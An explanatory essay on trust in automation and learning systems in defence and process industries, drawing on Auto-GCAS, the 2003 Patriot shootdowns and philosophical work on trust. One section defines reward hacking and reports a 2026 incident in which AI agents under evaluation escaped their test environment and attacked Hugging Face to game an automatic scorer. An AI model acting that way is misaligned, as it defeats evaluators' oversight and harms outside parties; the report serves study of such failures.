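# Trust in self-learning systems in military and industrial high-hazard work

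## Trust in automation and the basics of learning systems

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers ask why pilots, plant operators and soldiers hand tasks to automatic equipment or refuse to, and whether that choice fits what the equipment can do. Since the 1970s they have mostly studied autopilots, process controllers and alarms. These are fixed automation, which follows rules its designers wrote and behaves the same way until someone rewrites them.

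A self-learning system learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error, and further learning may change that behaviour after people have come to depend on it. Such systems are now entering high-hazard work in defence, aviation, nuclear power and process industries such as chemicals, oil and paper, where an error can kill people or wreck a plant. Most of what researchers know about trust in automation comes from studies of machines that did not learn, so this section starts with those.

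### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's much-cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the person's attitude. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on a system for a given task and setting.

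In a hypothetical chemical plant, an automatic controller holds a reactor at a set temperature by opening and closing a cooling valve. The night operator distrusts it because it let the temperature swing the week before, but two pumps have just tripped and she has no hand free, so she leaves it on. She relies on it without trusting it. The day operator trusts it completely but still runs the reactor by hand during start-up, because site procedure requires manual control. Neither attitude affects how well the controller works. Engineers tuned it for one feedstock, and it deserves reliance there, but it responds too late on another that reacts faster. A survey of the two operators' trust would not reveal this limitation.

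Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to action. Lee and See define it as an attitude because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people rely on a machine, and these influences are hard to separate from trust when trust is defined as behaviour. Under a behavioural definition, the night operator would count as trusting a controller that she thinks is bad.

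Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) falls short of it. The day operator's trust is calibrated if it drops when the fast-reacting feedstock arrives and recovers when the old one returns. Lee and See also describe how finely trust can track capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. With poor specificity, a person trusts or distrusts the whole installation without distinguishing between its modes or between one hour and the next. In fixed automation, capability varies from hour to hour mainly because of faults and changing surroundings. In a learning system, it can also vary because the system itself changes.

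### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on its operators, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

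Lee and See give an example of disuse from the process industries, where operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, discusses reluctance to use automation and cites the crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen.

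According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. Suppose a gas detector catches 99% of real leaks, gives a false alarm on 1% of the checks when there is no leak, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a leak. A million checks then include 100 leaks, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator who starts to ignore the detector is responding reasonably to experience, but will also ignore the alarm when there is a real leak.

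Automation bias, a form of misuse, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard contrary information, even when that information is right. It produces errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not signal it. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See describe, looks like an error of omission. The automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

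People who readily trust automation can be better at noticing when it fails. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure participants' complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. If they are right, telling operators to be more suspicious is a poor remedy for misuse.

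### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information an operator would need to trust automation appropriately into three categories, which they call the bases of trust.

Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. The temperature log shows this for the reactor controller. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An operator who knows that the controller responds to temperature but not pressure can predict where it will fail. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. If a controller was built for steady running, even a good temperature log gives operators no reason to trust it during start-up.

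People use one ground for trust to infer another. They take a long good record as a sign of a sound mechanism, and they use what they know of the designer's intent to predict how the machine will perform on a new task. Lee and See infer from studies of trust between people that trust is fairly stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. After a failure, a person who knows only the record has no other basis for trust, but someone who also understands the mechanism can often tell whether the failure was a fluke, a broken sensor or a sign of something worse.

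### How F-16 pilots came to trust a ground collision system

Most research on trust in machines comes from laboratories, where nobody's life is at stake, but F-16 pilots provide an unusually full record from service. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from g-forces flies a sound aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, that draws on Air Force statistics, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. The pilot can override the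 system or switch it off.

ASASI's slides date the system's development to 1983 or earlier and describe fierce resistance from pilots. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that some people in the Air Force believed good pilots do not crash, and even that these crashes weeded out the weak.

The engineers of Auto-GCAS put not annoying the pilot ahead of avoiding collisions, the system's purpose. Their design principles, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not impede the pilot and avoid collision. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which was prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot. In tests for Auto-GCAS, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort and rated their anxiety at that moment. From these flights the engineers derived a "nuisance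 budget" of 1.5 seconds, the time between the moment when a pilot would stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment at which a maximum-effort recovery just clears the ground. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system does not activate before they would have pulled up themselves.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report interviews with 15 experimental test pilots. The pilots' trust depended mainly on the system's freedom from false alarms. It also depended on knowing the system's reliability (its designers aimed to prevent 98% of such crashes) and on two features that made it predictable: a pair of chevrons on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches, and a recovery manoeuvre that pilots learn in training. These reasons for trust concern the system's performance and process.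 A case study by Koltai and colleagues, apparently of the same 15 people, adds a reason close to purpose. Pilots said that a good opinion of the development team had raised their trust before they flew with the system, though test pilots who know the engineers personally are easy to persuade.

*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots in operational squadrons over three years of service.

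| Year of study | Pilots in survey | Pilots in interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Lyons's summary of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off, though an early save helped. By the second year, trust depended mainly on the system's performance, and Lyons identifies the rescue of a student pilot, recorded on video, as the turning point. Lockheed Martin shows footage of such a rescue, in which a student in Arizona loses consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft rolls upright and pulls away from the ground as he comes round. By the third year, the system was part of the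 pilots' curriculum, and they found it understandable and predictable.

The upward trend is probably real, because it fits concrete changes such as the growing number of saves and the new training, but the record has weaknesses. The number of survey respondents fell by almost half, and the slides do not show whether the same pilots answered each year. The laboratory that ran the study had also helped develop the system. Accounts of the first year differ in tone. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded from that year's interviews, in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The difference may come from method, since a pilot who expresses healthy scepticism in an interview can seem well calibrated and still give a middling score on a survey.

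Even in the third year, about two thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation. They based their trust in the system's performance on other people's experience, which they knew from stories and video. This was sound reasoning because the aircraft all ran the same rules, so a rescue in Arizona was evidence of what the software would do over Syria.

The studies offer less evidence on whether pilots' high trust in Auto-GCAS is calibrated. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. The system's benefit is easier to document. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while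 Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites a report that the US Navy and Marine Corps are to install such a system on their F/A-18 fighters.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence missile system shows the same kind of automation failing badly. Its software sorted radar objects by rules that engineers had written. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. A Patriot system also wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* took these facts from the summary of an official report, which still called Patriot a substantial success and said it had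 apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. On those figures, two of the eleven objects it destroyed were friendly aircraft.

The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. According to MIT Technology Review, the 40 American batteries were highly automated, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The task force said that heavy missile attacks would require such a design because crews would have no time to consider each target. In 2003 the batteries faced a modest number of missiles, and coalition aircraft flew overhead throughout. The operators' level of trust might have suited a heavy attack but was far too high for these conditions. SpaceNews reports that the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

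Overtrust explains only part of it. The equipment that electronically checks whether an aircraft is friendly performed very poorly, according to the task force. The Patriot batteries also had little or no contact with other sources such as AWACS radar planes, which were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told them to hold their fire. An operator who doubted the software would have had little other information to check it against. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise" and saying it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

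In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the shootdowns were misuse, specifically commission errors, because crews let wrong classifications stand and missiles were launched. But the crews were doing what the Army had taught them, in the role the system's design had left them, which looks much like abuse of automation by the organisation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist John Hawley drew lessons from the incidents for the more autonomous systems the Pentagon was then planning. None of these failures required machine learning. Engineers can write a classifier for one kind of battle and see it used in another, and an army can teach its people to accept whatever the screen shows. With written rules, though, investigators can find and read the rule that failed.

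### What a learning system is

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input and *w* stands for all the adjustable numbers in the function, called parameters. In a model that inspects welds in steel pipes, *x* could be an X-ray image of a weld, and the output would be a label such as "sound" or "cracked". Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody chooses their values by hand.

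Engineers choose the training data instead. For the weld inspector, these might be several thousand X-rays, each with the correct label. A training procedure runs the images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and changes *w* slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this many times. The final values of *w* determine how the model will label any image, including images unlike anything in the training set. No line in the program defines what a crack looks like, so engineers have no criterion for cracks that they can point to and defend, as they can with the 1.5-second figure in Auto-GCAS.

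Engineers keep some examples, called test data, out of training because a model can do very well on its training examples by, in effect, memorising them. Performance on the test data is better evidence of how the model will perform on new cases, as long as those cases resemble the test data. A difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift.

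In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores instead of correct labels. It takes actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula scores the results. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A model for the reactor's cooling valve might gain a point for every minute the temperature stays within two degrees of the target and lose fifty for every emergency shutdown. Designers choose the formula and build the simulator, but the model's way of working the valve comes from training and may be one that no control engineer would have thought of.

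How a model learned does not determine whether it is still learning. For example, engineers can train a valve controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator for a month, then stop training and install it with its parameters locked.

### Three ways of putting a learned model to work

A frozen model keeps the value of *w* set in training while it is in use. Under periodic update, engineers replace one frozen model with a retrained or new one at intervals. With in-service learning, *w* changes during operation in response to what happens.

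If the weld inspector is a frozen model, an X-ray that it labels "cracked" in January will get the same label in December, so evidence about the model accumulates. If human inspectors recheck 5,000 of its labels over the year and find ten wrong, that error rate applies to the model still in use, but only for that year's welds. If the factory buys a different X-ray machine in November, the error rate may change even though the model hasn't.

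A system can have memory without learning. A controller that averages the last ten minutes of readings may respond differently to the same temperature at noon and at one o'clock. It is still frozen, because the same reading after the same history always produces the same response. Industrial controllers have worked this way for decades.

If the factory retrains the weld-inspection model every month on its latest X-rays, a worker with a year's experience of it has worked with twelve versions. The 5,000 rechecked labels average roughly 417 per version, and only the latest batch is direct evidence about the model in use. The older labels are still relevant because successive versions learn from overlapping data, but it is not obvious how much weight to give them.

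Fixed automation changes too, and pilots have some relearning to do after a software upgrade. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, spring 2026) described Auto-GCAS on the F-16 as still being expanded and upgraded. But an engineer who rewrites a rule can identify that rule, and testers can concentrate on the situations it governs. Retraining a learning system may change every parameter at once, and the new model may misjudge welds that the old one got right even while its overall score improves.

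The third machine is a controller on the factory's heat-treatment furnace. It adjusts its own parameters every hour, using the temperatures from the hour before, and goes through more than 8,000 settings in a year. The version that testers approved at installation is soon replaced, so they can test only the learning procedure and the limits around it. Two controllers that were identical when they left the supplier will develop different settings because their furnaces differ. A good report from one furnace is then rather weak evidence about the other, so the kind of story that persuaded the F-16 squadrons is much less useful here.

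The furnace also shows that the distinction is not always clear. Suppose that a separate program tested each new setting on a standard set of cases and installed it only if it passed. By the definitions above, this would be periodic update, though very frequent, because a tested and unchanging model would be in charge at every moment. That would greatly help an engineer who has to argue that the furnace is safe, but it would hardly help the operator, because nobody can get to know a controller in an hour. An update is checked before it takes effect and in-service learning is not, but the pace and size of the changes may matter more for the operator's trust. A controller that is allowed to shift one setting by only a few per cent is, for most purposes, close to fixed automation, however it is classified.

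Lee and See developed their three grounds for trust (performance, process and purpose) for automation that did not change, and learning complicates each one differently. A system can build a performance record only if it stays the same for long enough. Trust in the process requires a mechanism that people can follow, but a trained model has parameters where older machines had rules. People still decide a learned system's purpose, but their intent now shapes its behaviour only through the data and scoring formula they chose. Which of these grounds can still justify reliance when behaviour is learned, and what would have to replace the others?

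## Predicting what a system will do and knowing why

Soldiers trust a rifle and the soldier next to them for different reasons. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) used this difference to ask whether troops can trust autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They concluded that soldiers have neither kind of reason to trust such weapons, and that the way armed forces bought weapons, trained people and deployed both gave soldiers no way to develop that trust. They were writing about near-future weapons, but much of their argument applies to any machine that acts in ways its users did not foresee.

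### Thin and thick trust

Roff and Danks, in the slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call the two attitudes thin and thick trust. Thin trust comes from knowing what something will do. It requires predictable, reliable behaviour and extends only to known contexts. Thick trust comes from knowing why someone acts, and it can extend to contexts that neither party has met before. In Lee and See's terms, thin trust rests on performance, while thick trust draws on process and purpose. The argument has four premises:

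1. Thin trust is enough for equipment. A soldier needs a vehicle to be predictable, and the only "why" behind its behaviour is mechanical.
2. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because conditions on a battlefield change quickly and training cannot cover them all.
3. An autonomous weapon does not support thin trust. It can do something new in a familiar context, and it adapts when the context changes.
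4. An autonomous weapon does not support thick trust either. It has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts.

It follows that more autonomy means less trust, which Roff and Danks call paradoxical. They limit the conclusion to near-future weapons and to current training, doctrine and practice.

David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, explained the fourth premise in an earlier essay about self-driving cars, *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (Danks, 2017). He writes that his wife may not know exactly how he will drive, but she trusts him because she knows how he reasons at the wheel. People work out each other's reasons by assuming that others think roughly as they do, and this goes wrong with machines. A passenger who sees a ball roll into the road expects the car to slow down, because a child may follow. But the car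 might detect only an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing.

The conclusion is about justified trust, but people can also trust a system without good grounds, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. In a Modern War Institute commentary also called *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) presents some evidence about attitudes from a survey of US service members, who were asked about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a near-equal power. They trusted the machines more when the machines were non-lethal, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. That fits the claim about autonomy, but it doesn't show that they distrusted machines because they couldn't know the reasons for the machines' decisions. They may have thought that a supervised machine would kill fewer of the wrong people.

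### Planning and learning

The slides separate planning autonomy from learning autonomy, and each undermines trust in a different way. A system that plans works out its own sequence of actions towards a goal, possibly using fixed rules written by engineers. For example, the software in an unmanned supply vehicle might pick the quickest safe route from a map and the latest reports of enemy positions. Its programmers may be unable to say which road it will take tomorrow, but they can replay the calculation afterwards and see that it estimated the valley road to be eleven minutes faster than the ridge.

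A system can also learn without planning. The weld inspector only labels images, but its labels can change with each retraining and follow no written rule.

Some systems combine planning with learned judgement. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched through possible sequences of moves and used trained models to judge them. Andras, Esterle and colleagues (2018) write in *Trusting Intelligent Machines* that even expert players can hardly retrace how a successor, AlphaGo Zero, arrived at its moves.

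| | Behaviour written by designers | Behaviour learned from data or trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | Auto-GCAS: users can predict the action, and engineers can read the rule | Weld inspector: a frozen version repeats itself, but it has no readable rule |
| Planning | Supply vehicle: the route may surprise, but engineers can recover the reason | AlphaGo: the move may surprise, and experts struggle to recover the reason |

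Roff and Danks say that human ideas of belief and desire are especially likely to fail when applied to learning systems. In the table, the supply vehicle weakens only thin trust, because someone can still find out why it acted. The frozen weld-inspection system mainly weakens thick trust. AlphaGo weakens both, and a version that kept learning between games would be even harder to understand.

People easily lose this distinction when they summarise the argument. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British defence training card, contrasts "predictable" autonomy, which follows predefined rules, with "adaptive" autonomy, which learns. A commander who read only the card might expect no surprises from the supply vehicle because no part of it learns.

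### Predictable results from unpredictable actions

AlphaGo won its second game against Lee partly through a move that Danks says no human player would ever make. Nobody watching could have predicted the move, but by then it was reasonable to bet that the program would win. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) describes another case, in which AI navigation software for high-altitude balloons found unexpected ways to use the wind. An engineer who could not predict a balloon's path might still have had a good idea of how well it would navigate.

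So the third premise is too strong. Whether a system is predictable depends on what one needs to predict. If the supply vehicle has arrived before dark on 98 of its last 100 trips, the depot has reasonable grounds for thin trust, even if the vehicle never took the same route twice. But a soldier walking beside it needs to know whether it will turn left in the next second, which she can't predict from the arrival record.

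Danks seems to accept something like this. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, he says that what matters is "predictability with regard to what you intended". His example is a robot with orders to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in does not know how it will move through the room or what it will treat as hostile. A commander can tolerate surprises in the robot's path, which is like AlphaGo's strange move. Whom it treats as hostile matters much more, because that decides whether it has done the job or committed a crime. Go has rules that settle who has won, but no comparable rule settles whether a robot cleared a room properly when one of the people inside was trying to surrender.

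Good results must also carry over to new conditions. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust naive when it rests only on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is weakest in war, where an enemy tries to make it false. Danks expects adversaries to construct situations that make a weapon misperceive its surroundings, much as a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A refinery has breakdowns and unusual feedstocks but seldom faces an adversary, and its engineers can define an operating domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) and mostly keep to it. Roff and Danks's argument is therefore weaker in the process industries than on the battlefield. Even for weapons, *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that unpredictability limits how, when and where forces may use them but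 does not justify rejecting them altogether.

### How well soldiers know one another's reasons

Soldiers probably have less insight into the people they trust than the second premise implies. One of Danks's examples of trust between people is a patient who trusts her surgeon to cut out a tumour. Most patients have met their surgeon once or twice and know little about how he decides where to cut. They know that he is qualified, that colleagues watch his work and that he would have to answer for a disaster. Similarly, a platoon that calls for a helicopter to collect its wounded has usually never met the pilot, and trusts her because of her role and training.

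If soldiers can trust people on the basis of their roles, Roff and Danks's standard for trusting machines is too strict. Soldiers would need good grounds for expecting a system to stay within acceptable limits in a new situation, but they would not need to know its reasons in each case. Testing and certification might provide some of those grounds.

The pilot also has common sense, which no certificate mentions. Nobody has to tell her not to land on the wounded. People supply thousands of such conditions themselves, so training has to cover only the rest. A learned system may lack any of them, like the car that avoids the ball but does not allow for a child running after it, and its good behaviour elsewhere does not show which ones are missing. A weaker form of the premise still holds. Soldiers can trust strangers in new situations largely because they share human common sense, which they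 cannot assume a machine has.

### Working animals

Armed forces already depend on dogs, which are neither equipment nor comrades. A handler whose dog searches for explosives cannot predict its path through a building. She does not share its reasons for searching either, because the dog searches to get a ball and does not know what a bomb is. But she knows what attracts it, how heat tires it and how it looks when it is unsure. This knowledge of the dog's dispositions applies a little beyond the conditions they have trained in, and she does not need to attribute human motives to the dog to have it.

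Attributing human motives to animals can go badly wrong. *The Elephant in the Room*, a book chapter on trust between people and animals, refers to the story of Gelert the faithful hound. In the familiar Welsh version, a prince finds the dog covered in blood beside an empty cradle and kills it, then discovers the child unharmed next to the wolf the dog had fought off.

Trust based on dispositions looks like the most promising model for learned systems, but dog handlers have advantages that a machine's users lack. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs fear and enjoy much the same things. Two learned systems with the same job may fail in unrelated ways if they learned from different data. Dogs also change slowly, while an engineer can replace a model overnight.

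### The view that people can only rely on machines

Some philosophers think the search for the right kind of trust in AI starts from a mistake. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that had said people should trust AI. *Keep Trusting*, which defends the idea of trustworthy AI, reports that even a member of that group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called it "conceptual nonsense".

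Ryan breaks trust into five parts. When someone trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes him competent, is vulnerable to what he does, may feel betrayed if he fails, and thinks he acts from goodwill or from a commitment to her. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not those of betrayal and motive, because it feels nothing and nobody can hold it responsible. If a computer won't start or a dog tears up the couch, the owner feels disappointed, not betrayed. Ryan also borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

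Much of this dispute is about words. Ryan's "reliance" includes the confident attitude that Lee and See call trust. A pilot who feels sure that Auto-GCAS will save her has that attitude, and Ryan could describe it accurately without the word "trust".

Several replies try to widen the concept of trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, respond to a similar argument about medicine. They hold that people can trust medical AI if we don't assume that trust exists only between humans. *Hybrid Trust* (2023) proposes an attitude midway between trust and reliance. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, review an account by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. On this account, a machine needs no goodwill to be trustworthy, because its obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers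 intended it to do and what a history of success has established as its job. Critics doubt that something without consciousness or intentions can have obligations. A system that keeps learning raises a further difficulty, because earlier versions of it earned the history of success.

Song and colleagues prefer to attribute trustworthiness to a network of the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding legal institutions. On this view, the network can deserve trust in the full sense even if the machine is only reliable. This is close to Ryan's position, because he accepts that people can trust the organisations behind AI.

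The remaining dispute is about responsibility, where Ryan's worry matters in practice. Some philosophers argue that it is unfair to blame designers for what a learning machine does, because nobody had enough control over it. Ryan replies that a company cannot give up responsibility for its product because the product acts differently from how it was designed, and he fears that talk of trusting AI makes that excuse easier to use. Danks says that in Western armed forces, the person who deployed an autonomous weapon would be held responsible for its failure.

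Ryan's argument also reveals a tension in Roff and Danks's argument. They want trust that comes from understanding a weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", yet they say in their slides that it doesn't have human beliefs or desires. If it has none, soldiers can still learn its dispositions, as a handler learns a dog's. Ryan would call this well-informed reliance, and a soldier could be satisfied with that.

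### When the training score differs from the aim

Asking what designers built a machine for is often a good way to learn how it tends to behave if its automation is fixed. For example, the nuisance budget in Auto-GCAS came directly from its engineers' wish not to annoy pilots. Designers' aims do not translate as directly into a learned system's behaviour, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well.

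The learned controller for the reactor's cooling valve gains a point for each minute the temperature is in range and loses fifty for each emergency shutdown. A cautious way of working the valve might keep the temperature in range for 440 minutes of an eight-hour shift and never cause a shutdown, scoring 440. A bolder way might average 470 minutes in range but cause one shutdown every ten shifts, an average loss of five points per shift, scoring 465. Training will therefore favour the bolder way. But if a shutdown actually cancels the benefit of 1,000 minutes in range, the bolder way is worth only 470 minus 100, or 370, and the designers have trained a controller they would not have wanted.

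Training looks for the parameters *w* that give the highest average score *R*. The designers care about the real value of the result, *U*, but use *R* because *U* is hard to measure. *R* and *U* may agree in every case the designers thought of, but if training finds behaviour that earns a high *R* and a low *U*, it will favour that behaviour. A model that learned to send cold water past the thermometer could get a perfect score while the rest of the reactor overheated.

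Researchers call this reward hacking, and a serious incident in July 2026 seems to have involved it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that analysed the incident at OpenAI's request. The agents put nearly all their effort into the score instead of the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. They already had a way of producing answers without solving the problems as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept those answers.

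OpenAI also reported that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. This is a concern for high-hazard work because a system might do what its designers intended on routine jobs but not on the hardest ones, and its good record on routine work would give the operator no warning.

METR based its conclusion about motive partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The attack also happened during an evaluation, so it does not by itself show that a training score caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question METR wants investigators to answer is whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs. A controller with one valve also has far fewer ways to go wrong than an agent that writes its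 own programs.

Designers of fixed automation also misjudge things, as Patriot's did. But a written rule stays as its author wrote it, while training searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour nobody foresaw. AlphaGo's winning move came from such a search, so engineers who forbade all surprises would lose much of what they wanted from learning.

To the user, a clever solution and a bad shortcut can look the same. The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* describes hypothetical disaster-relief software that gives rescuers tasks which seem odd to them individually but are right for the whole operation. A rescuer given an odd task cannot tell whether it serves the operation or whether the software has improved a measured response time by neglecting a distant village. Knowing that the designers meant to save lives will not tell her which is true. It would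 help her more to know what they measured to score the software, and when a plan could score well but lead to a poor rescue.

### Handlers, whole-unit training and acquisition

In their slides, Roff and Danks suggest three ways soldiers might come to trust an autonomous weapon, and they think armed forces may need all of them. A specialist could handle the weapon, as handlers work with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

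A handler has time to learn one system's habits, and the rest of the unit can then rely on a person whose judgement they know. Software has an advantage over dogs here, because handlers of identical frozen models can pool what they learn. But the unit then depends on one soldier, who may be wounded or posted elsewhere, and a major update could make much of her knowledge obsolete. Danks himself argued in 2017 that watching a self-driving car cannot produce interpersonal trust, because people will misread the reasons for what it does. A handler who only watches her weapon faces the same problem.

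Training with the whole unit gives more soldiers this experience and lets them learn which of the weapon's unexpected behaviours are harmless. They also get better at predicting what it will do in the conditions they practise. But it follows from Roff and Danks's own second premise that training cannot include every context that war produces. Low-stakes missions may even encourage overtrust, because a weapon can behave well for months in exercises where nobody is trying to deceive it.

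Changing acquisition seems the most important of the three, because the handler and the unit both need information that only developers and buyers can give them, including how the designers scored the system, which shortcuts they found and removed during training, and where they expect it to fail. The Auto-GCAS test pilots met the engineers. An army cannot arrange that for every soldier, but it can specify in the contract what the engineers must disclose.

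Britain has moved some way in this direction. According to the training card, Roff and Danks give a rather different list (better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation), and JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, requires all three. Continuing evaluation is a useful addition because it could reveal when a handler's knowledge is out of date.

How well any of this would work is mostly guesswork. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) found that trust in such systems was underdeveloped in the armed forces and that there was little evidence on it. More trust is not always the right goal, either. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) observes that defence forces need their personnel to trust these technologies, because personnel who don't will be unwilling to use them. This gives forces a motive to raise trust whether or not it is warranted.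 If soldiers trust a weapon less because they can neither predict it nor find out what goals it is pursuing, their trust may be well calibrated.

Governments have mostly focused on human control. In *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, McFarland (2022) notes that the idea of relying on trust is almost absent from regulatory discussions. Danks also wants human control, with a person deciding before each mission whether to launch the weapon. But he warns that the weapon may be impossible to recall, so that person needs good reason to expect it to behave acceptably after launch.

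## Why trust depends on training data as well as design

If a weapon uses fixed automation, examining its design can help a commander judge whether it will behave acceptably after launch, because the design contains the rules. But much of a learned system's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers could read every line of the program and still not know how it will label a vehicle or a weld.

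### How the same program comes to behave differently

Suppose a weld-inspection model has one parameter, *w*. It measures the longest dark line in an X-ray and labels the weld "cracked" if the line is longer than *w* millimetres. Its training code sets *w* halfway between the longest line that human inspectors accepted and the shortest they rejected. At one factory, the inspectors accepted lines of up to 2 mm and rejected everything from 4 mm up, so *w* is 3. At another factory, which makes thicker pipe, they accepted lines of up to 5 mm and rejected everything from 7 mm up, so *w* is 6. The first model labels a weld with a 4 mm line "cracked" and the second labels it "sound", although the factories run identical programs.

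In general, training code is a procedure *A* that turns data *D* into parameters, *w* = *A*(*D*). The architecture is the form of the function *f*, and the system's output for an input *x* is *f*(*x*, *A*(*D*)). The argument for looking at data then has three steps:

1. The same architecture and training code can produce different behaviour if the data differ.
2. So nobody can tell what the system will do by inspecting only *f* and *A*.
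3. So the grounds for trusting the system must include evidence about *D*.

In the simple case, an engineer could avoid the conclusion by reading *w*, since its value, 3, completely describes the model's behaviour. That doesn't work for a model with billions of parameters.

The first step also holds for large models. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) further trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.2, each on a different set of questions and answers about computer security. One copy recommended passwords of at least eight characters, and the other recommended three or four.

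### Whether data are simply part of the design

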